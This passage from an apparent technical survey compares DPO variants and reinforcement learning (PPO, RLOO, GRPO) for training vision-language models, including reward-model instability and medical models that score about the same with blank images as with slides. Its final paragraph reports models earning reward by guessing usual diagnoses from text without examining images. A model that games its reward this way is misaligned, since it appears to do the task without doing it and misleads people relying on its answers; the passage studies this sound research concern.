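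Ranking both answers on both images is close to running DPO on mirrored pairs, and its results are similar to Pair-DPO's, with overlapping intervals. Using a second image that merely looked similar gave lower group accuracy than imitation on seven of the eight models. Like the mDPO paper, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues therefore found that the benefit of an image comparison depends on the second image making the answer wrong, this time on a newer model and a different task.

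### DPO against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the objective and the source of the answers together. Besides PPO, developers use RLOO, which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. For two answers with rewards $r_1 > r_2$, and leaving out the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, RLOO pushes in the direction

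$$\tfrac12\,(r_1-r_2)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2)\big].$$

This is the direction DPO would push if $y_1$ were chosen and $y_2$ rejected. The size of the push depends on the difference in reward. GRPO removes this dependence by dividing by the standard deviation, so every such pair gets equal weight, as it does at the start of DPO. With two answers per prompt, these methods differ from online DPO mainly in how they weight the pairs as training goes on. They differ more from ordinary DPO, because the current model writes the answers and something has to score them.

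The Apple study by Amirloo and colleagues shows how much can depend on that scorer. When they trained a reward model on POVID, both PPO and RLOO were unstable, although DPO worked on the same pairs. Their reward model had probably learned to spot edited answers, and such a model is no use for scoring new ones, which reinforcement learning requires. DPO doesn't need those scores, so it can use pairs that are unsuitable for training a reward model.

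With a reward model trained on VLFeedback, PPO and RLOO ran properly but didn't reliably beat DPO. Since the same algorithm worked with one dataset's reward model and failed with another's, the study doesn't show whether DPO or reinforcement learning is better in general. A fair test would give both methods the same prompts, scorer and number of new answers. Otherwise, a win for GRPO or PPO over ordinary DPO could come entirely from fresh data.

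Rewarding the final answer also lets a model learn to answer from the text without using the image. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested three medical models trained with reinforcement learning on their slide questions. Patho-R1 scored 41.7% with the slides and 39.8% with blank images, ScaleReasoner-R1 scored 21.8% and 21.7%, and MedVLM-R1 scored 27.4% and 27.9%. Reinforcement learning may not be the cause, since LLaVA-Med, which was trained by imitation, scored 32.9% with both. But a model that correctly guesses the usual diagnosis gets the same reward as one that reaches it by examining the slide.
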